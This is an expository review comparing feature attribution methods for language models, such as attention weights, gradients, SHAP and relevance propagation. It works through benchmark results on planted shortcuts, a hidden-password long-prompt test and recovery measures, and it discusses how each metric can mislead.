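Bastings and colleagues didn't test attention weights, but Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) did in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative, so the articles were the only clue to the label. A recurrent classifier with one attention layer learned to use them and reached over 97% accuracy.

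If attention weights identified the important words, nearly all the attention should have gone to the articles. They received 8.6% of it and made up 7.9% of the words. Over 11 training runs, they received an average of 10.3% of the attention. Redundancy among the articles can't explain the low share, because a classifier that attended only to one "the" would still have put 100% of its attention on articles.

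In a second version, only the articles in the first half of each review indicated the label, while those in the second half were random. One model attended almost entirely to the informative articles, but over 11 runs they received only 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. When the informative articles were in the second half instead, they received 12.0%, about the same as the random ones.

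The classifier probably didn't need to attend to the articles because its recurrent encoder could copy the clue to other positions, as in Pruthi and colleagues' experiment. The attention weights may therefore have been high on hidden states that mattered. But a developer would not have learned from the heatmap that the classifier relied on articles.

Zhou and colleagues got better results with models that first select some words and then classify the review from those words alone. In the first version of the test, all but one of these models picked out the articles about as well as possible given the number of words they had to select. In the second, the models selected almost only articles, though they sometimes chose uninformative articles and left out informative ones.

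The same study tested saliency methods on images with planted artefacts. SHAP did best, but on average it gave only 69% of the score to an altered region that covered 40% of the picture. The methods also tended to detect the presence of a watermark better than its absence. The same difficulty arises with text. A classifier can label a review negative partly because a certain word is missing, and a heatmap can't highlight a missing word. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* doesn't test this, because its shortcuts mark both labels with a token.

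### A message hidden in a long text

Zhang and colleagues tested methods on prompts of up to 10,000 tokens. Each prompt begins with general instructions and ends with the question "What is the password to get into the zone of Hagazin?" In between are long passages on unrelated subjects, with one sentence hidden among them that gives the password as "Yin". After checking that the model answers correctly, they score every input token for its effect on the answer and compute

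hit ratio = (scores of the instructions, hidden sentence and question) / (all scores).

The table shows results for Mistral-7B, averaged over different positions of the hidden sentence. AT2, from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, weights attention heads by learned coefficients. AtMan and Attention Bias Optimization (ABO), Zhang and colleagues' own method, change the attention that tokens receive. The last two columns, calculated from the hit ratios, show the average score of relevant tokens divided by the average score of irrelevant ones.

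| Method | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens | Hit ratio, 10,000 tokens | Relevant to irrelevant, 1,000 tokens | Relevant to irrelevant, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.2% | 0.7% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gradient norm | 10.2% | 1.2% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Gradient×input | 13.6% | 1.8% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 15.5% | 3.7% | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| AtMan | 20.2% | 3.1% | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 5.6% | 3.3 | 8.2 |
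| ABO | 45.3% | 15.4% | 10.7 | 25.2 |

ABO also had the highest hit ratio at every length on the two other models, Llama 2 7B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The gradient norm's hit ratio never exceeded 12% on any of them. On Llama 2 with 4,000 tokens, gradient×input did slightly worse than giving every token the same score. The ranking of the attention-based methods varied more. When the answer had several tokens, AtMan overtook AT2 on Mistral, by 5.4% to 3.2% at 10,000 tokens.

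The last two columns show that every method distinguished relevant from irrelevant tokens better at 10,000 tokens than at 1,000. This suggests that existing methods do not collapse on long prompts, contrary to what Zhang and colleagues conclude. The hit ratios fell because the number of relevant tokens stayed at about 72 while the number of irrelevant ones grew more than tenfold. The result is still bad for someone reading a heatmap, because at 10,000 tokens AT2 gave 94% of its total score to text unrelated to the password. In Zhang and colleagues' 1,000-token example, much of the misplaced score went to punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of".

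### Has attention overtaken gradients?

The hidden-message test appears to reverse the earlier results. With planted clues, the gradient norm was nearly perfect on BERT, and raw attention was hardly better than chance in a recurrent classifier. In the hidden-message test, three methods built on attention beat both gradient methods. However, none of the three uses raw attention weights unchanged, and part of the reversal comes from the measure used.

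Precision depends only on how a method ranks the tokens, while the hit ratio depends on the size of their scores. Suppose a method gives each of the 72 relevant tokens in a 10,000-token prompt a score of 10 and every other token a score of 1. The ranking is perfect, but the hit ratio is only 720/10,648, or 6.8%. Squaring all the scores raises it to 42% without changing the ranking. The hit ratio therefore favours methods that concentrate their scores on a few tokens, and ABO includes a penalty meant to concentrate them. A method could even get a hit ratio of 100% without finding the hidden sentence, by giving all of its score to the question mark at the end of the prompt.

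Zhang and colleagues' pruning test from the previous section avoids this problem because it uses only the order. The attention-based methods did best there on Qwen3-14B, and the accuracy of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model shows the same pattern:

| Tokens removed | Equal scores | Gradient norm | Gradient×input | AtMan | AT2 | ABO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.8% | 65.3% | 65.1% | 66.5% | 66.9% | 67.1% |
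| 90% | 4.3% | 38.1% | 38.5% | 49.5% | 51.0% | 58.7% |
| 95% | 0.0% | 9.4% | 9.0% | 31.3% | 32.5% | 47.0% |

Concentrated scores therefore don't fully explain the advantage of the attention-based methods. But that advantage is small when half of the tokens remain, and large only when the prompt must be very short. The gradient norm also performs much better here than its hit ratio suggests. With 90% of the tokens removed, selecting tokens by gradient norm gave 38.1% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for equal scores.

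The hit ratio also assumes that the unrelated text has no influence on the answer. Whether that is true depends on what a method means by "mattered". The unrelated tokens compete with the hidden sentence for attention, so a small change to one of their embeddings can slightly change the probability of "Yin". A measure of sensitivity should therefore give each of these tokens a small but nonzero score, and nearly 10,000 such scores can add up to most of the total. Zhang and colleagues could have checked the assumption by changing or removing parts of the unrelated text and measuring the probability of the answer. Without that check, the low hit ratio shows that the gradient norm is a poor way to locate the hidden sentence, but not that it measures sensitivity incorrectly.

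The comparison also leaves out integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, the two main methods designed to overcome the weaknesses of simple gradients. So it can't show that attention is better than saliency methods in general.

### Relevance propagation on long prompts

Pan and colleagues tested FlashTrace on Qwen3-8B alongside AttnLRP, the version of relevance propagation for transformers. They also tried integrated gradients, but it ran out of memory on most of the long texts, even with 400 gigabytes available. The model had to find some of the facts hidden in a long text, or follow a hidden chain of variable assignments. They measured recovery, the share of the relevant tokens that a method ranks in the top tenth of input tokens. Recovery depends only on how the tokens are ranked, and a random ranking would recover 10% on average.

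*DeltaTrace* used the same texts in October 2026. Its method is based on gradient methods, but it replaces each gradient with the average slope between two runs of the model, one with the real tokens and one with their replacements. For the function min(1, a + b) from earlier, the gradient at a = b = 1 is 0, but the slope between a sum of 0 and a sum of 2 is 0.5, so each token gets a score of 0.5. The table shows the paper's recovery figures for Qwen3-8B.

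| What the model has to find | AttnLRP | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values for two keys | 21.5% | 46.3% | 67.2% |
| Values for eight keys | 7.6% | 7.7% | 13.6% |
| Two values of one key | 25.4% | 53.5% | 77.8% |
| Eight values of one key | 15.9% | 19.5% | 25.2% |
| A chain of two variable assignments | 83.4% | 72.4% | 93.8% |

DeltaTrace, which works backwards from the output, found more of the relevant tokens than FlashTrace, which relies on attention weights and value vectors, so the attention-based method no longer leads on these newer tests. DeltaTrace also had higher recovery on all ten tasks of this kind with Qwen3.5-9B, such as 71.9% versus 52.9% for two keys. That model replaces some of its attention layers with a recurrent memory, which has no softmax weights to read.

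AttnLRP's results depend heavily on how researchers set up the test. On the chain of two assignments, Pan and colleagues reported a recovery of 21.2% for AttnLRP and 69.8% for FlashTrace. For the same model and texts, also using the top tenth, *DeltaTrace* reports 83.4% for AttnLRP and 72.4% for FlashTrace, which puts AttnLRP 11 percentage points ahead instead of almost 49 behind. One likely reason for the change is that *DeltaTrace* ranked only the passage's tokens, so the instructions and the question no longer took up places near the top.

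AttnLRP's low scores in the first four rows may have a similar cause. They match the figures in Pan and colleagues' paper, which used AttnLRP to explain only the final answer and discarded any credit that went to the model's reasoning. DeltaTrace was used to explain the reasoning and the answer together, so the gap between the two methods can't be attributed to their rules for tracing credit alone.

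One test used questions that require several facts. Each method ranked whole sentences, and it succeeded on a question if the top-ranked 30% of the passage included all the supporting sentences. AttnLRP succeeded on 42 of 48 questions, DeltaTrace on 41 and FlashTrace on 36. With so few questions, the difference between AttnLRP and DeltaTrace is too small to show which is better, but the results do show that relevance propagation can work on long texts.

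AttnLRP's memory use is still a problem. *Tracing the Evidence* reports that, on a model that processes images and text, AttnLRP needed 87 gigabytes at about 3,000 tokens, while the paper's own method needed 31. Methods that work backwards don't necessarily need so much memory. On 16 of the shorter texts, DeltaTrace needed at most 19 gigabytes for Qwen3-8B, including the model itself, and took about as long as FlashTrace.

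Relevance propagation also did better than plain gradients in a test of real errors, where nobody had planted the important tokens. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* took 60 cases where a model had failed at tasks such as mathematics, coding or following instructions, and masked the tokens each method ranked highest. Masking the tokens chosen by AttnLRP or by an older version of relevance propagation fixed the failure in every case, but masking those chosen by the gradient did not always fix it.

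A good result on one model may not carry over to another. Arras and colleagues checked relevance propagation against words that a grammar parser had marked as relevant, and found that the quality of the explanations differed between model families. They could not identify the cause. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend that developers first train a similar model that has to use a known feature, and check whether the chosen method finds that feature before using the method to explain the real model.
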